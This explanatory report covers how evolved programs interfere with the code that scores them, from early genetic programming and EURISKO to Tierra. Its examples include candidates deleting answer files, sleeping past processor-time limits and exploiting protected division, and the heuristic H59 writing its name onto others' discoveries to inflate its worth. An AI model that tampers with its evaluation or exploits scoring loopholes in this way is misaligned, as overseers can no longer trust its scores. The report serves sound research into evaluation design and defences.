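# Evolved programs that interfere with their own fitness evaluation, from early genetic programming to LLM-driven search

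## How a program under test can affect its own score

Genetic programming is a way to search for computer programs in which a computer runs each program in a population, scores its behaviour, and makes new programs by mutating and recombining the best. John Koza, the computer scientist who named the field, did his first run in October 1987, on a pair of linear equations and the Fibonacci sequence. Researchers have since used the method for curve fitting, image analysis, industrial control and repairing faulty software. In the newest systems of this kind, a large language model writes the new programs in place of random mutation.

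Most optimisation methods score something inert, such as a list of numbers describing the shape of a wing. Genetic programming scores programs by running them, usually on the same computer as the scoring code. A candidate (a program that the search has produced but not yet scored) may write to files, use up memory, or never finish. Sometimes these effects reach the scoring code or the scores of other candidates. Interference is anything a running candidate does, beyond returning an output, that affects the evaluation machinery or the scoring of other candidates.

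### The genetic programming loop

*A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) sets out the whole procedure in seven lines. The system creates a population of random programs from a fixed set of building blocks. It runs each program and calculates its fitness, then selects one or two parents, with a probability that depends on fitness, and makes children from them. It repeats the evaluation and breeding until it finds an acceptable program or meets another stopping condition, such as a maximum number of generations, and then returns the best program found.

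Programs usually take the form of trees. In the tree for max(x+x, x+3*y), the variables and constants are the leaves, and the operations (addition, multiplication, max) are the branching points. Crossover copies one parent and replaces a branch of the copy with a branch copied from the other parent. Mutation changes a randomly chosen part of a single parent.

The fitness function is the rule that turns a candidate's behaviour into a score. *Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf, Nordin and colleagues, 1998) gives a small example in which the goal is a program that turns 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9 into 2, 6, 20, 56 and 90, as x² + x does. A candidate that computes x² returns 1, 4, 16, 49 and 81. Its errors are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9, which add up to a score of 23, where zero would be perfect. Researchers can add terms for program length or execution speed, but in the plain version selection depends only on the total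 error, which doesn't reflect how the candidate arrived at its answers or what else it did on the way.

A candidate made of additions and multiplications can do little except return a number, so it has little opportunity to interfere with its own evaluation. A candidate written in a richer language may be able to alter the code that scores it. Banzhaf and colleagues point out that almost all computers keep programs and data in the same memory, as arrays of integers, so one program can alter another by changing some of those integers. Someone therefore has to build any barrier between a candidate and its scoring code.

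### What the scoring code does, step by step

*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*, by Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a system that repairs bugs in ordinary C programs. Each candidate is itself a C program, so it can open files and call the operating system. The system compiles the candidate, runs it on a handful of tests and adds up the weights of the tests it passes. Each test of behaviour that the program must keep has a weight of 1, and the test that exposes the bug has a weight of 10. If there are five tests of behaviour to keep and one that exposes the bug, a perfect score is 15.

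The harness is the code and files that evaluate a candidate program. For compiled programs, a harness typically goes through seven steps, and the candidate could interfere with any of them.

1. Copy the candidate into a working directory. The new candidate is not running yet, but an earlier one may have filled the disk or left files where the copy should go.
2. Compile it. Failure here is common and mostly harmless: 32.19% of the variants in Weimer and colleagues' experiments did not compile, and the system gave them a fitness of zero. A candidate can still exhaust the compiler's memory, and some languages let source code execute instructions during compilation.
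3. Run it under a limit. The candidate may loop forever. It may also start a second process that outlives the first, or sit idle under a limit that counts only processor time.
4. Collect its output. A candidate can print without end until the disk is full, or write into a file that the harness reserves for another candidate's output.
5. Compare the output with the expected one. The oracle, the part of a test that decides whether an output is right, needs the correct answers from somewhere. If they sit in a file that the candidate can write to, the candidate can overwrite or delete it (one program-repair run did lose its answer files this way).
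6. Read the exit status, the number that a program hands back to the operating system when it ends. Zero conventionally means success, so a candidate that quits early with a zero may pass for one that finished its work. If the test code shares a process with the candidate, an early exit also ends the test code before it has checked anything.
7. Record the score. A candidate with access to the list of scores could change an entry, its own or another's.

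A wrong score can also persist if the system reuses it. In an average successful trial, Weimer and colleagues' prototype spent 54% of its time running tests and another 30% compiling. To save some of that time, it stored each score and reused it for any variant with the same source text. If a variant scored well by luck, later copies of it received the same score without being tested.

The same paper notes that each candidate's fitness is independent of every other's, which is why a harness can evaluate many of them in parallel. This is true of the formula, but it is true of actual runs only if no run leaves anything behind for the next one. Leftovers would do the most damage in steps 1, 5 and 7. Weimer and colleagues advise running the tests in a virtual machine or a similar sandbox (an enclosure that restricts which files, processes, memory and network a candidate can reach), and they warn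 that the ordinary separation of memory between processes may not be enough. For example, a program that removes a temporary file could in theory evolve into one that deletes every file on the system. They add that time limits, already standard in software testing, matter even more when the programs under test may contain infinite loops.

In general, the harness cannot inspect candidates beforehand and skip the ones that never stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that applies the checker to its own text and does the opposite, looping if the verdict is "halts" and halting if the verdict is "loops". Either verdict would be wrong, so the checker cannot exist. Many individual programs are easy to decide (one with no loops or jumps always ends). According to Banzhaf and colleagues,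 the difficulty arises once the building blocks make the language Turing complete, meaning able to express anything a computer can compute. Addition and a conditional jump are enough for that. From then on, they write, a genetic programming run has to limit execution time somehow. Such a limit also cuts off slow candidates that would have finished with the right answer.

### Crashing, stalling, tampering and loopholes

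The evaluation of a candidate program can go wrong in four ways. The candidate can crash the harness, so that its own failure also makes the scoring code fail. It can stall the harness by not ending, which prevents evaluation from continuing. It can tamper with something the harness reads, such as an answer file, a stored score or another candidate's output. It can also use a loophole, returning an output that earns a high score from an intact harness without doing the intended task.

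Whether a fault crashes or stalls the evaluation depends as much on the harness as on the candidate. Weimer and colleagues illustrate their method with a faulty program for computing the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 0 and 55, it prints the correct answer, 55, and then loops forever. If the harness enforces a time limit, the program just fails the test, but without one it stops the whole search. Similarly, a crash is routine when the candidate runs in its own process but serious when it shares a process with the harness.

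The paper also gives an invented example of a loophole, in which a variant of the program discards the algorithm, prints the second number and exits. This gives the right answer for 0 and 55, but for 1071 and 1029 it prints 1029 instead of 21. The variant doesn't tamper with anything, and every step of the harness works as designed. The score is accurate for the one test used, but that test was badly chosen.

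This report counts crashing, stalling and tampering as interference and treats loopholes separately because the remedies differ. Time limits and sandboxes address interference, and they work even if nobody knows the right answer to the task. But even a strict sandbox would not change the divisor variant's score, whereas a second test with 1071 and 1029 as input would lower it. Extra tests, in turn, give no protection against a candidate that can delete the answers to all of them.

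Researchers have not always kept the two apart. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected first-hand anecdotes from people who work with evolving programs and simulated organisms. Under the heading of misspecified fitness functions they tell three stories about one program-repair system, GenProg, within two paragraphs. In one, a "repaired" sorting program always returned an empty list, which the tests accepted as being in order. That is a loophole. In another the answer files vanished, which is tampering, and in the third the candidates slept forever under a limit on processor time, which is stalling. The grouping makes sense for a collection about surprise, because in every case the researchers had asked for something other than what they wanted. It is less helpful to someone building a harness, who needs to know whether to write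 a better test or a better wall. (Nor does the collection give any idea of how often each thing happens. The editors chose its contents from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits".)

Some cases are borderline. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 class tournament in five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unbounded board, where an evolved player won many games by requesting moves absurdly far away. Its opponents expanded their representation of the board to include the move, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. In another story from 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving a controller to brake aircraft on a carrier deck, and some candidates applied a force so large that the simulator's number overflowed to zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing. Both candidates only returned a value. By the definition above, the aircraft case is a loophole, though it relied on a bug in the harness. The tic-tac-toe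 case is harder to classify because the player's moves crashed other programs, and in a tournament those programs help determine its score.

### How an accident spreads

None of the four outcomes requires foresight or intent. People who describe them tend to use words like "cheat" and "outwit", as do Lehman and colleagues, who also state that evolution lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity. In Weimer and colleagues' system, a mutation deletes a statement, swaps it for another, or inserts another after it, each with a probability of one third. The new statement is a copy of one from elsewhere in the same program. If the program contains a statement that removes a file, a copy may eventually land where it removes the wrong file. The process includes no description of the harness, but if the accident happens to raise the candidate's score, selection favors that candidate.

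A program that gets the best score by interfering with its evaluation can spread quickly through the population. Tournament selection, a common way to choose parents, draws a few candidates at random, keeps the best of them, and repeats until there are enough parents. Luke (2006), in *TournamentSelection.java*, a source file from a widely used genetic programming toolkit, gives seven as a common tournament size and credits Koza with popularising it. Suppose a population of 1,000 has a single best candidate, and the winners of 1,000 tournaments of seven fill the next generation. Luke's code can draw the same candidate more than once, so the chance that a given tournament includes the best one is 1 − (999/1000)⁷, or about 0.7%. Over 1,000 tournaments, the best candidate gets about seven copies on average, and the chance that it gets none is below one in a thousand.

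After that the copies help one another. If they make up a share p of the population, a tournament misses all of them with probability (1 − p)⁷, so their expected share in the next generation is 1 − (1 − p)⁷. Starting from one copy, and leaving out mutation and crossover, the expected numbers are roughly these:

| Generation | Tournaments of seven | Tournaments of two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
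| 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 48 | 4 |
| 3 | 290 | 8 |
| 4 | 909 | 16 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 32 |

The time this takes is called takeover time. Rudolph, a computer scientist at Dortmund, defines it as the expected number of rounds before copies of a single best individual make up the entire population. He credits the idea to Goldberg and Deb. Their paper, *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, shows that tournaments of two behave, in expectation, like a scheme that hands out copies according to rank. For a population of size n, it derives a takeover time under that scheme of about log₂ n + log₂(ln n), or about 13 generations for 1,000 candidates.

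Poli and colleagues count it as a merit of tournaments that one extraordinarily good program cannot immediately swamp the next generation. Seven copies in 1,000 is consistent with that, but a run may last a hundred generations, and five generations is still early. A tournament's result depends only on which score is higher, not on the size of the gap, which holds back a brilliant program but also helps a marginal one. A false score one point above the rest spreads exactly as fast as one a thousand points above. Under proportionate selection, which Goldberg and Deb also analyse, the size of the gap matters, so a candidate with a score of 15 in a population that averages 5 can expect three copies.

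Real runs are more complicated than the table. In one example run, Banzhaf and colleagues set the probability of crossover at 90%, so most children differ from their parents, and the side effect spreads only to those that inherit the responsible code intact. But a false score may affect the result without spreading. Weimer and colleagues' search ends as soon as one variant passes every test, and the system then trims that variant and returns it as the repair.

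Tampering can also raise every candidate's score at once. For example, if a program deletes an answer file and the harness treats a missing file as a match, every candidate may get a perfect score, and the one that deleted the file gains no advantage over the others. Luke's code breaks ties in favour of the candidate it drew first, so from then on it effectively picks parents at random and the search has no direction.

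## Restricted languages and step limits, 1958 to 2011

Researchers in genetic programming first controlled evolved code by limiting what it could express, since a candidate made only of additions and multiplications can do little harm. But even in a very small language, a candidate with division can divide by zero, and one with loops or jumps can run forever. Researchers mostly dealt with division by zero by redefining the operations, and with endless runs by capping run time.

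### An imaginary computer

In 1958 and 1959, R. M. Friedberg tried to get a computer to write its own programs for fairly simple problems. As Banzhaf and colleagues describe them, his programs were 64 instructions long and worked on a row of 64 bits. An instruction could change any bit or jump to any other instruction. Friedberg's learning procedure tried many programs and chose, for each position, the instruction most often associated with a successful result.

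Free jumps make endless loops easy to produce. If instruction 5 jumps to instruction 9 and instruction 9 jumps back to 5, the program never ends, and a search that tries hundreds of thousands of random instructions will produce many such pairs. The learning procedure therefore needs a rule for when to stop a program.

The rest of the computer was in less danger, because the programs ran on a machine that did not exist. The Harvard Crimson reported in January 1958 that Friedberg had simulated a theoretical computer called "Herman", connected to a "teacher" and a "learner", on an IBM 704. The operands of an instruction could refer only to the simulated machine's own data and instructions, so a bad program could scramble its own 64 bits and nothing else. (Designers of digital organisms later used simulated computers too, as in Tierra, where, according to Cho and Ray (1995), in *An Evolutionary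 Approach to Program Transformation and Synthesis*, programs compete for processor time and memory.)

Friedberg had limited success. On one of the simplest tasks he could think of, his learner made several hundred thousand errors before it first succeeded. By simple probability, a task combining two of that difficulty would take several hundred thousand times as long, perhaps a million hours of computer time. Most sequences of machine instructions do nothing useful, and most random changes to a working one break it. Later researchers therefore had a reason unrelated to safety for restricting the language, because more random programs do something worth scoring in a well-chosen language.

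### Languages in which every program runs

Cramer (1985) began with a small language that was not fully Turing equivalent. Adding two statements, :SET and :BLOCK, turned it into JB, in which a program is a list of statements that can call one another. Crossover caused problems in JB, presumably because a call to statement 4 changes meaning when it moves into a program with a different statement 4. Cramer's next language, TB, replaces each call with the called statement itself, so programs are trees and crossover can swap whole branches.

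Cramer's programs could use only a few global integers. The search was for a program that multiplies, and it produced one 72% more often than a control sample did. Even with this restricted language, Cramer reduced the fitness of long programs and used a timeout to stop programs that ran too long. David Goldberg wrote in 1987 that a program that ran out of time still received a fitness score.

A restricted language can still need a timeout. Even if it allows only loops with a fixed number of passes, so that every program must end, four nested loops of 1,000 passes each will run the innermost statement a trillion times.

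Trees became the standard form after Koza's 1992 book. Banzhaf and colleagues remark that many people use "genetic programming" to mean only the evolution of trees. These trees depend on a rule called closure, which requires every building block to accept anything that another can return. Crossover can then graft any branch onto any tree, and the result will still run.

If every block takes numbers and returns a number, most combinations satisfy closure automatically. Division is an exception because it has no answer when the divisor is zero. The usual remedy is protected division, often written %, which checks the divisor first and returns a fixed value, normally 1, if the divisor is zero. Designers can treat square roots and logarithms in the same way. Here is a small tree that needs the protection:

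```
      %
    /   \
  10     −
        / \
       x   3
```

This tree computes 10 ÷ (x − 3). When x is 5, it returns 5. When x is 3, ordinary division would raise an error that could end the whole run. Protected division returns 1 instead, so the evaluation continues.

With protected division, the tree returns −10,000 at x = 2.999 and 10,000 at x = 3.001, but at exactly 3 it returns 1, which is unrelated to the values on either side. Some effects of protected division are harmless or even useful. For example, x % x equals 1 for every x, including zero, so any tree with a variable can make the constant 1.

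Others are less welcome. The expression 0 % (x − 9) returns 1 when x is 9 and 0 for every other x. This makes it a test for equality, although the building blocks include no such test, and a candidate can use it to correct its answer on a single test case. In the earlier example, the goal is x² + x and the test inputs are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9. The candidate x² has a total error of 23. Adding 9 × (0 % (x − 9)) removes the error at 9 and lowers the total to 14, so selection favors the new candidate, although its output for every other number is unchanged. A candidate made of five such terms, with the right multipliers, would reproduce all five answers and have zero error, but it would return 0 instead of 12 for x = 3.

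This is a loophole, since the harness works as designed. Random variation is unlikely to assemble all five terms, but one term is a fairly small branch. The aircraft-braking simulator described earlier had a similar weakness. When a default value replaces an error, selection will favour candidates that trigger the error if the default helps their score.

Other designers penalized the candidate for the error. In gene expression programming, a relative of genetic programming, a program that makes a calculation error gets a fitness of zero and cannot pass on its genes. In one example population of 20 random programs, six scored zero, either because of such an error or because they solved none of the test cases. This rule prevents the equality trick, but it also eliminates a candidate that is right everywhere except at one input that causes an error. If most candidates score zero, few are left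 to select from.

A third approach is to repair a program before running it. Banzhaf (1993), in *Genetic Programming for Pedestrians*, added transcription, editing and repair steps so that users of ordinary genetic algorithms could evolve programs. He tested the method on predicting sequences of whole numbers. Designers can also build a language in which any sequence of instructions is legal, such as Push, which was made for genetic programming. Push programs can still loop arbitrarily, so they need a limit on running time.

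Without closure or repair, a search may spend much of its effort on programs that can't run. *Genetic algorithms in Forth* (2018) describes a search over programs in Forth, a language whose instructions pass values to one another on a shared stack. The search discarded most of its candidates for faults such as incorrect syntax or an invalid signature (the wrong inputs or outputs). It also failed to find a program for the Fibonacci numbers until its developer supplied one of the key steps. The resulting 12-instruction program worked only from the third number on.

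Restricted languages also limited what the field could evolve. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) quotes an earlier literature review that found that most papers evolve logical or arithmetic functions and that no evolved program contains more than two nested loops. The review calls this a glass ceiling and attributes it more to the fragility of code under mutation than to safety measures. The evidence above suggests that these causes are hard to separate, because the same small languages addressed both fragility and safety. The finding also helps explain why interference was rare in ordinary genetic programming, since few candidates were capable of it.

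### Answers from programs that never finish

A tree of arithmetic operations cannot store a result and reuse it later. Teller (1994), in *Turing completeness in the language of genetic programming with indexed memory*, pointed out that traditional genetic programming is not Turing complete and therefore cannot solve many problems. The paper added indexed memory, a row of numbered cells that a program can read and write. This makes the system Turing complete, so by Turing's result on halting, no general procedure can determine whether any given candidate program will halt.

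In a second paper that year, on indexed memory and the halting problem, Teller discussed an "anytime" method for getting an answer out of an evolved program. The program can keep its current best answer in a memory cell and improve it as it runs. The harness reads the cell when time is up, whether or not the program has finished.

For example, suppose the task is to find the square root of 2. A candidate starts with 1 in its answer cell and repeatedly replaces the number there, y, with the average of y and 2/y. The cell holds 1.5 after the first pass, about 1.41667 after the second, and about 1.414216 after the third, which is within 0.000003 of the true value. The program contains no instruction to stop, so it would fail under a rule that counts only finished programs, but it would get a nearly perfect score under an anytime rule.

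The method's weakness is that a program's score depends on when the harness reads the answer cell. A program that only counts upwards in that cell passes through every positive whole number, including the right one, and gets credit if the harness reads the cell at the right step.

Some tasks avoid the problem because they have a built-in time limit. In the experiments that *The Genesys System* describes, a simulated ant has 200 time steps to cover as much as it can of a broken trail on a grid. The experimenters don't have to decide whether a controller has finished, because one that goes round in circles takes no longer to evaluate than a good one and is scored on the trail it covered.

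Other tasks usually use a timeout because, as Langdon (2022) explains in *A Trillion Genetic Programming Instructions per Second*, a candidate in an endless loop has low fitness but takes a lot of computing time to evaluate. He adds that the right limit depends on the application, and that researchers who choose different limits for the same benchmark get subtly different systems with the same name.

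A limit of 10,000 instructions stops a program at the same point on any computer, but the effect of a limit in seconds can depend on the machine and its load. Langdon's fastest run, for instance, used 16 threads of a shared machine while other people's jobs occupied the other 32, and the operating system could slow the processor down. On such a machine, a candidate that normally finishes just inside a time limit may exceed it when the load is high.

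Maxwell proposed a way to make the choice of limit matter less. His "coroutine" model, as Langdon describes it, runs the population the way a time-sharing operating system runs its users' programs. Each candidate gets a short turn on the processor to work on its fitness tests. If the results so far show which candidates should become parents, the system stops there. If a comparison is too close, those candidates get further turns to collect points.

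Suppose two candidates in a tournament have each had one turn. The first has passed six tests, while the second is still in a loop on its first test. The system can pick the first without finding out whether the second would have halted, and the second has used no more processor time than the first. The comparison can go wrong if the second candidate was only slow to start and would eventually have passed every test. Langdon therefore describes the saving in time as a trade-off, since noise from unfinished comparisons may drive evolution in another direction.

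Teller and Andre applied similar reasoning to the number of tests. According to Langdon's summary, their system runs only enough tests to predict reliably which candidate would win the tournament if all the tests ran. Running fewer tests gives a candidate fewer chances to get stuck, but the system still needs protection against the first test never ending.

### How many random programs halt

*The Halting Probability in von Neumann Architectures* (Langdon and Poli, 2006) examines what share of linear programs ever stop. These programs are lists of instructions like those an ordinary processor runs. The paper's mathematical results for an idealised machine suggest that the share is vanishingly small. Simulations agreed with the theory. They used T7, a small machine with finite memory and seven instructions: an addition, a jump, a conditional branch and four that copy data. Langdon and Poli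 concluded that search spaces of this type contain at most a vanishingly small fraction of usable solutions.

In related work they modelled the execution of a T7 program as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. In this model, the probability of halting is proportional to one over the square root of the program's length. A rough argument leads to the same formula. Suppose a program has 10,000 instructions, each jump lands on a random one, and the program ends only if execution runs past the last instruction. Because execution meets a new jump every few instructions, the program can end only if a jump lands very near the last instruction, and each jump has a chance of only a few in 10,000 of doing so.

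A program of 10,000 instructions will probably land on code it has already run within about 100 jumps (the square root of 10,000), for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group are likely to share a birthday. It then tends to follow the same path again, so it gets only about 100 chances to halt. At odds of a few in 10,000 each, these give a halting probability of a few per cent. A program of a million instructions gets about 1,000 chances at odds of a few in a million, which give a halting probability of a few tenths of a per cent.

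Although the share of programs that halt shrinks as programs get longer, their number still grows enormously, because every extra instruction multiplies the number of possible programs. The result also describes programs drawn at random. After the first generation, a genetic programming system breeds mostly from parents that halted, or at least scored some points, and many children differ only slightly from their parents. So only 10% of a population could loop even if 99% of the programs in the search space do.

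The share of programs that halt also depends on the machine. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015) notes that one can easily imagine a language that can express every computation but in which most programs halt for trivial reasons, or one in which most hang. For the languages it considers more natural, on grounds from algorithmic information theory, it proves that the share of halting programs among those up to a given length does not converge to any value as the length grows. Langdon and Poli's result is therefore best read as a statement about machines like T7, in which jumps can go anywhere. Its figures don't apply to a language that replaces free jumps with counted loops.

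### Native machine code and Java bytecode

Protected division and step limits both rely on an interpreter, a program that reads and carries out a candidate's instructions one at a time. The interpreter in Langdon's system, GPquick, reads a candidate stored as a row of one-byte codes and looks up the function that carries out each code. A candidate can do only what those functions do, and an interpreter of this kind can count steps and stop at any of them.

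GPquick also sets aside a fixed block of memory for each candidate at the start of a run, so a growing candidate can't take memory from the others. The unused end of a block may contain junk from earlier generations. That junk is harmless in an interpreted tree because the interpreter stops where the tree ends.

Interpreting evolved programs is slow because every operation involves a lookup and a function call. Almost all genetic programming systems interpret their candidates anyway, according to Langdon, but compiling can be worthwhile when each candidate has to run on many test cases. Conventional compilers are also slow, so some researchers generated machine code inside the genetic programming system. Peter Nordin evolved executable machine code, which needed no translation. His work led to Discipulus, which evolved binary code for Intel processors.

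With native code, the processor executes any valid instruction that comes next. If the candidate and the harness share memory, a mutation that changes the address in a store instruction may make the candidate overwrite the harness. A mutation that turns an addition into a backward jump may create an endless loop, with no interpreter to count the iterations.

A designer can recover much of the lost protection by controlling how the code is written. The system can draw instructions from a short list of safe ones and replace them whole, so that mutation never flips individual bits within an instruction. It can restrict instructions to the processor's registers or a reserved block of memory. It can protect the final instruction, which returns control to the harness, from mutation and crossover. To prevent endless loops, it can forbid backward jumps or attach a counter to each one. Division needs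 either code that checks the divisor or a handler that catches the processor's error signal.

These checks add little to the candidate's running time, so native code keeps its speed advantage. But a designer's mistake is more serious than it would be with an interpreter. If the designer overlooks one dangerous instruction, nothing else inside the process protects the harness from the candidate, and only the operating system can intervene. It can stop a process after a set time, though a limit on processor time would miss candidates that sleep, like GenProg's.

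Java bytecode, the compact form in which Java programs are usually distributed, falls between the two. By 2011, a system called FINCH was evolving programs in this form. The Java virtual machine normally verifies bytecode before running it, checking, among other things, that each instruction will find operands of the right type and that each jump lands at the start of an instruction. A candidate that fails these checks never runs. The virtual machine also checks array positions while a program runs, so a candidate can't write past the end of an array into other data.

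But a program that passes verification can still loop forever. If it has access to Java's standard library, it could also use legal calls to delete a file or shut down the virtual machine, along with any harness running in it. The designer still has to choose which calls the search may use, just as Koza's successors choose the building blocks of a tree.

### The cost of a timeout

Even with a timeout, the harness has to wait for each looping candidate until the limit expires. Suppose that a generation has 1,000 candidates. Of these, 900 finish in 0.1 seconds each and 100 loop until a timeout of 10 seconds. The candidates that finish take 90 seconds between them and the loopers take 1,000, so the loopers, a tenth of the population, use 1,000 of the 1,090 seconds. Shorter timeouts reduce the waste quickly:

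| Timeout | Time on loopers | Total time | Share spent on loopers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 1,000 seconds | 1,090 seconds | 92% |
| 1 second | 100 seconds | 190 seconds | 53% |
| 0.2 seconds | 20 seconds | 110 seconds | 18% |

Looping programs rarely become parents, but mutation and crossover keep producing new ones, so selection doesn't eliminate the time lost to them. If every generation is like this one, 100 generations take about 30 hours with the 10-second timeout and about three hours with the shortest timeout.

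More hardware doesn't solve the problem either, at least when the system has to finish one generation before it starts the next. Langdon reports that in some of his parallel runs, a single evaluation took far longer than the others and the whole population had to wait for it. Those slow candidates were enormous trees, but a looping program would have the same effect. With 1,000 processors, one for each candidate in the example, a generation would take 10 seconds instead of 0.1.

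Maxwell's model would work well here. Giving each of the 1,000 candidates a first turn of 0.1 seconds takes 100 seconds. By then 900 have finished and the other 100 have probably accomplished little, so the system can settle most comparisons without giving the looping programs another turn.

In this example a timeout of 0.2 seconds loses nothing, because every candidate that finishes does so within half that time. In other cases the loss can be large. *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* considers the eight possible three-bit programs for a simple machine, six of which eventually halt. Two halt at the first step and only one more halts by step 8, so a limit of eight steps would discard half of the programs that halt.

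Very short step limits are sometimes safe. *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* tested register-machine programs of up to 84 bits by running each for up to 100 instructions, then proved that any program still running at that point would never halt. But it also describes a family of programs that count to 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where each doubling of the count adds only a constant amount to the program's length. A limit that is safe for short programs is therefore soon too low for slightly longer ones.

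In an evolutionary search, slow candidates may be worth keeping. A simple sorting method that compares every pair of items needs 124,750 comparisons for a list of 500. With a limit of 100,000 comparisons, that method fails on the list although it is correct, while a candidate that returns the list unsorted finishes at once. If the score gives credit for each item in the right place, the candidate that does nothing may score higher, and the search loses a correct program that later mutations might have made faster. Researchers can reduce this problem by scoring the work done before the limit, as Cramer apparently did, but selection then favors finishing less strongly.

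## Early cases of manipulation, 1980s to 2001

Early genetic programming used small languages that gave most candidates no access to the code that scored them. But in one program from the early 1980s, the evolving rules could read and change almost any part of the program, including the code that rated the rules.

### EURISKO and the rule that claimed credit

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that looked for new concepts in fields such as number theory, circuit design and a naval war game, and for new heuristics, or rules of thumb, to guide its own search. The program altered pieces of its own code, tried out the results and kept the ones that scored well. A rule could therefore affect its own score, much as a candidate program can in genetic programming, although the program didn't breed a population.

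EURISKO stored what it knew in records called units, each with a set of named slots. Heuristics had units, as did weapons in the war game and operations on sets. One slot held the unit's worth, a number from 0 to 1,000 that reflected how useful the unit had been. Another named the unit's creator, which could be a person or a heuristic. The journalist Johnson recounts that at first every creator slot contained Lenat's name, and that heuristics' names filled more and more of them as the program worked.

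One of the first heuristics that EURISKO synthesised, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues could not see what it was doing so well. After monitoring it closely, they found that whenever the program made a new conjecture with high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. It therefore got credit for conjectures that other heuristics had found.

This is tampering, because H59 changed a record that the scoring code relied on. It was hard to stop because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard that Lenat added. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. Protecting the code would not be enough by itself, since H59 only had to write a name in a slot. The protected code would also have to control the list of discoverers, for example by filling it in based on which rule was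 running.

Another rule, which arose during what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and EURISKO should eliminate them. EURISKO chose that rule as one of the first to eliminate, which solved the problem. Some retellings say it was the very first, but Lenat's account does not. The case is close to tampering because the rule threatened to remove its competitors regardless of their merit. But heuristics in EURISKO normally judged and removed other heuristics, so the rule did not need to bypass any restrictions.

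EURISKO also damaged the system it ran on. Lenat wrote it in Lisp and gave it descriptions of about 200 Lisp functions, along with a general rule to replace a function with a faster one that often does the same job. One replacement it found was to use NCONC instead of APPEND. Both join two lists, but APPEND makes a new list, while NCONC saves time by altering the first list. This can break any other code that still uses that list. A test that measured only the returned value and the running time would rate NCONC higher and would not detect the damage.

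Later the program developed the concept of a Lisp atom, a basic symbol rather than a list. It then began to overwrite a field inside atoms and destroyed its own working environment. Lenat writes that this overwriting was hard to prevent once the program was capable of it. Nothing in his account suggests that the crash raised any rule's worth.

EURISKO's best-known success came from loopholes. It designed fleets for a national tournament of the war game Traveller and won in both 1981 and 1982. The game had well over a hundred pages of rules. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The referees applied the rules as written, so the first such hit left 100 people and did not affect the ship's ability to fight.

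In this case nobody on Lenat's side objected, because the goal was to win the tournament. Lenat says that most of what the program found concerned the fine details of the rules and had little application to real naval design. The organisers changed the rules for the next year, the usual remedy for a loophole. A rule change would not have stopped H59, because that required a barrier around the records.

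Lenat's first-hand account describes a system that he supervised. About every 12 hours of machine time, he went through the fleet-design results, deleted heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. He credited the tournament win roughly 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO. H59 was found because people looked at a suspiciously good score. Outsiders could not check Lenat's account against the code for decades, because he kept the code private until his death and copies were found in public archives only in 2023.

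### Containment in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray wanted programs that could copy themselves and evolve freely inside a computer, and at first he planned to keep them on an isolated machine. Ray (1991) explains in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that if such programs used the machine code of real computers, they might evolve into viruses that would be hard to eradicate because their code would keep changing. He therefore built Tierra, a simulated computer with its own machine language. The self-copying programs that evolve inside it, called digital organisms, are "nothing more than data" to the real computer. Friedberg's simulated machine had given the same protection thirty years earlier, though its programs could not copy themselves.

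Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes how Tierra allocates its two resources, memory and processor time. The memory holds about 60,000 instructions. A run starts with a single organism of 80 instructions, which finds its beginning and end and calculates its length. It then requests a memory block of that size and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. Only the owner of a block may write to it, but any organism may read or run the code in it. Once the memory is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing organisms from the front of a queue. Organisms move closer to the front as they age and when they make errors.

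Another routine, the slicer, gives each organism a short turn on the processor. If all turns are equally long, short organisms have an advantage because they need fewer steps to copy themselves. Ray could cancel this advantage by making the length of a turn proportional to the organism's size. With either setting, an organism in an endless loop uses up only its own turns, and the reaper eventually removes it, so Tierra doesn't need the step limits that ordinary genetic programming uses.

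Tierra also has no fitness function. An organism succeeds if it leaves copies, and Ray did not specify how it should do so. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Ray traces one of them to a change in a single bit. The original organism marks its parts with patterns of two do-nothing instructions, which can be written as 0 and 1. The pattern 1110 marks its end, and 1100 marks the start of its copying routine. A mutation in the third place turns 1100 into 1110, so the organism calculates its length from the wrong marker. It therefore produces an offspring of 45 instructions instead of 80, without a copying routine.

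That offspring can't reproduce alone. But when it calls the missing copying routine, Tierra searches the surrounding memory for the marker 1100, generally up to 200 to 400 instructions away. If a complete organism is within that range, the parasite runs its neighbour's routine and copies itself. The neighbour loses nothing directly, though the parasite competes with it for space. When hosts become scarce, most parasites are too far from a copying routine and die, and the hosts recover.

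Ray also found hyper-parasites, which exploit the parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control of the parasite's simulated processor and loads the hyper-parasite's location and length into it. From then on, that processor produces copies of the hyper-parasite.

In an ordinary genetic programming run, this would be serious interference, since one candidate takes over another's processor time. In Tierra it was a result of the experiment, because Ray wanted to study how organisms come to exploit one another and deliberately let them read and use each other's code. The memory protection, the slicer and the reaper kept working as designed, and there was no score to falsify. The same behaviour would be a problem if someone used Tierra for engineering. Ray proposed inserting useful software into organisms and rewarding them with processor time based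 on how well the software worked. If a parasite could earn that reward by running its neighbour's software, the reward would no longer measure the quality of the parasite's own software.

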